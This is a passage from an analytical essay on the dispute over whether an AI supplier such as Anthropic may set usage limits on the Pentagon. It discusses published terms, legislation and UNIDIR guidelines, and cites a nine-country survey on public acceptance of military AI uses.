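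The worst form of such control would be case-by-case approval. The Pentagon's negotiator said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions did work that way, the objection would be fair, because an officer under attack should not have to call a supplier who knows less about the situation.

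An elected government's right to decide on defence, however, does not automatically entitle it to buy a particular firm's product without conditions. To compel a sale, it needs a law that allows this. Otherwise it can buy elsewhere, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

A contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" gives voters less control than it seems to, because the Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and so decides much of what the clause allows. AI companies also sell abroad. In a dictatorship, tracking every dissident may be lawful, and few people would want a company to promise that government all lawful uses. If a supplier may refuse there, its right to refuse cannot depend on whether the use is legal. A democracy's decisions deserve more deference, but a company can respect them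 and still decline to help.

A company's refusal will often achieve little by itself. If four companies could do the job and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the government will still find a willing supplier about 94% of the time. Both sides in the dispute tended to overlook this, which equally weakens the fear that companies will disarm the state and the hope that their terms of use will protect anyone.

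### Between a veto and a blank cheque

Published terms would remove the most objectionable part of a company's power. The supplier would state its limits before the sale, apply them to every comparable customer and promise not to add new ones during the contract. It would not judge individual operations. If a dispute ended the relationship, the buyer would have time to replace the system. Generals could plan around the limits, and voters and competitors could see them. Published terms still depend on trust, because a supplier can't tell whether an army is keeping to them unless it can see how the army uses its model.

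Legislation is better than company terms for limits that ought to last. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and nobody could say that a company had imposed it. Courts or inspectors could examine records that a supplier never sees. A new law would also address Anthropic's complaint that existing law is out of date. But a legislature may take years to act, and a company has to decide much sooner whether to sign a contract. Company terms therefore make most sense as a stopgap, and a supplier that relies on them should say which law would make them unnecessary.

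The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is working on a framework for responsible behaviour by industry. Its head, Robin Geiss, said in October 2026 that the framework would consist of practical, voluntary guidelines in line with international law and human rights, according to Boston 25 News. He argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate within the law. UNIDIR planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Subcontractors matter because one company may train a model and another may install it in a weapon.

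Voluntary guidelines won't stop a company that wants a contract badly enough, but they could leave a company that refuses less isolated. If most suppliers and their investors promised to document a model's known failures, a government would find it hard to punish one company for doing so. The centre behind the framework has funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which may help the framework get a hearing in all five. The funding may also discourage wording that any of them would dislike, as happened in the treaty talks.

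### What the public accepts

Hegseth wrote that the president and "the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces. The nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues offers some evidence of what the public wants. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated each of the six military uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal and three lethal, with a different degree of automation in each group. The table gives average ratings for four countries and, in the last column, the simple average of all nine.

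| Use of AI | Britain | Germany | United States | China | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommend evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Control drones that jam enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identify targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
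| Suggest attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The public finds software that picks targets for people to approve almost as acceptable as software that reads satellite images. Even autonomous killing had an average acceptability rating above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain. Yet the same survey participants strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with average agreement ranging from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, and 6.05 in the United States.

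The wording may explain part of this. The question about autonomous killing described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, which sounds more like a ship's missile defences than a drone hunting people in a town. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would have opposed an offensive weapon more strongly. The averages also leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, whose share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

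In the survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they did not want to face a dangerous technology without having it themselves. The results cannot show whether this is the reason.

These results give neither side of the American dispute clear support. Americans want human control over killing in principle, as Anthropic does, but on average they lean slightly towards accepting a system that kills without it. The survey had no questions about surveillance or about whether a company should be able to impose limits. Its fieldwork ended three days after Trump's order, too early to measure any effect of the dispute.

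Public opinion can contribute partly to legitimacy, meaning a government's right to have its decisions accepted. If most citizens oppose a use that their government has adopted in secret, they have good grounds to demand a debate and a vote. Surveys can also expose a false claim that "the people" support a policy. They cannot replace a vote, because a person who answers an online questionnaire hasn't heard the arguments and isn't accountable for the result. They also cannot make it right to kill or spy on someone. The study did not cover Ukraine or any other country in an active war zone. The people a weapon is aimed at also have no say in a poll of the country that owns it.
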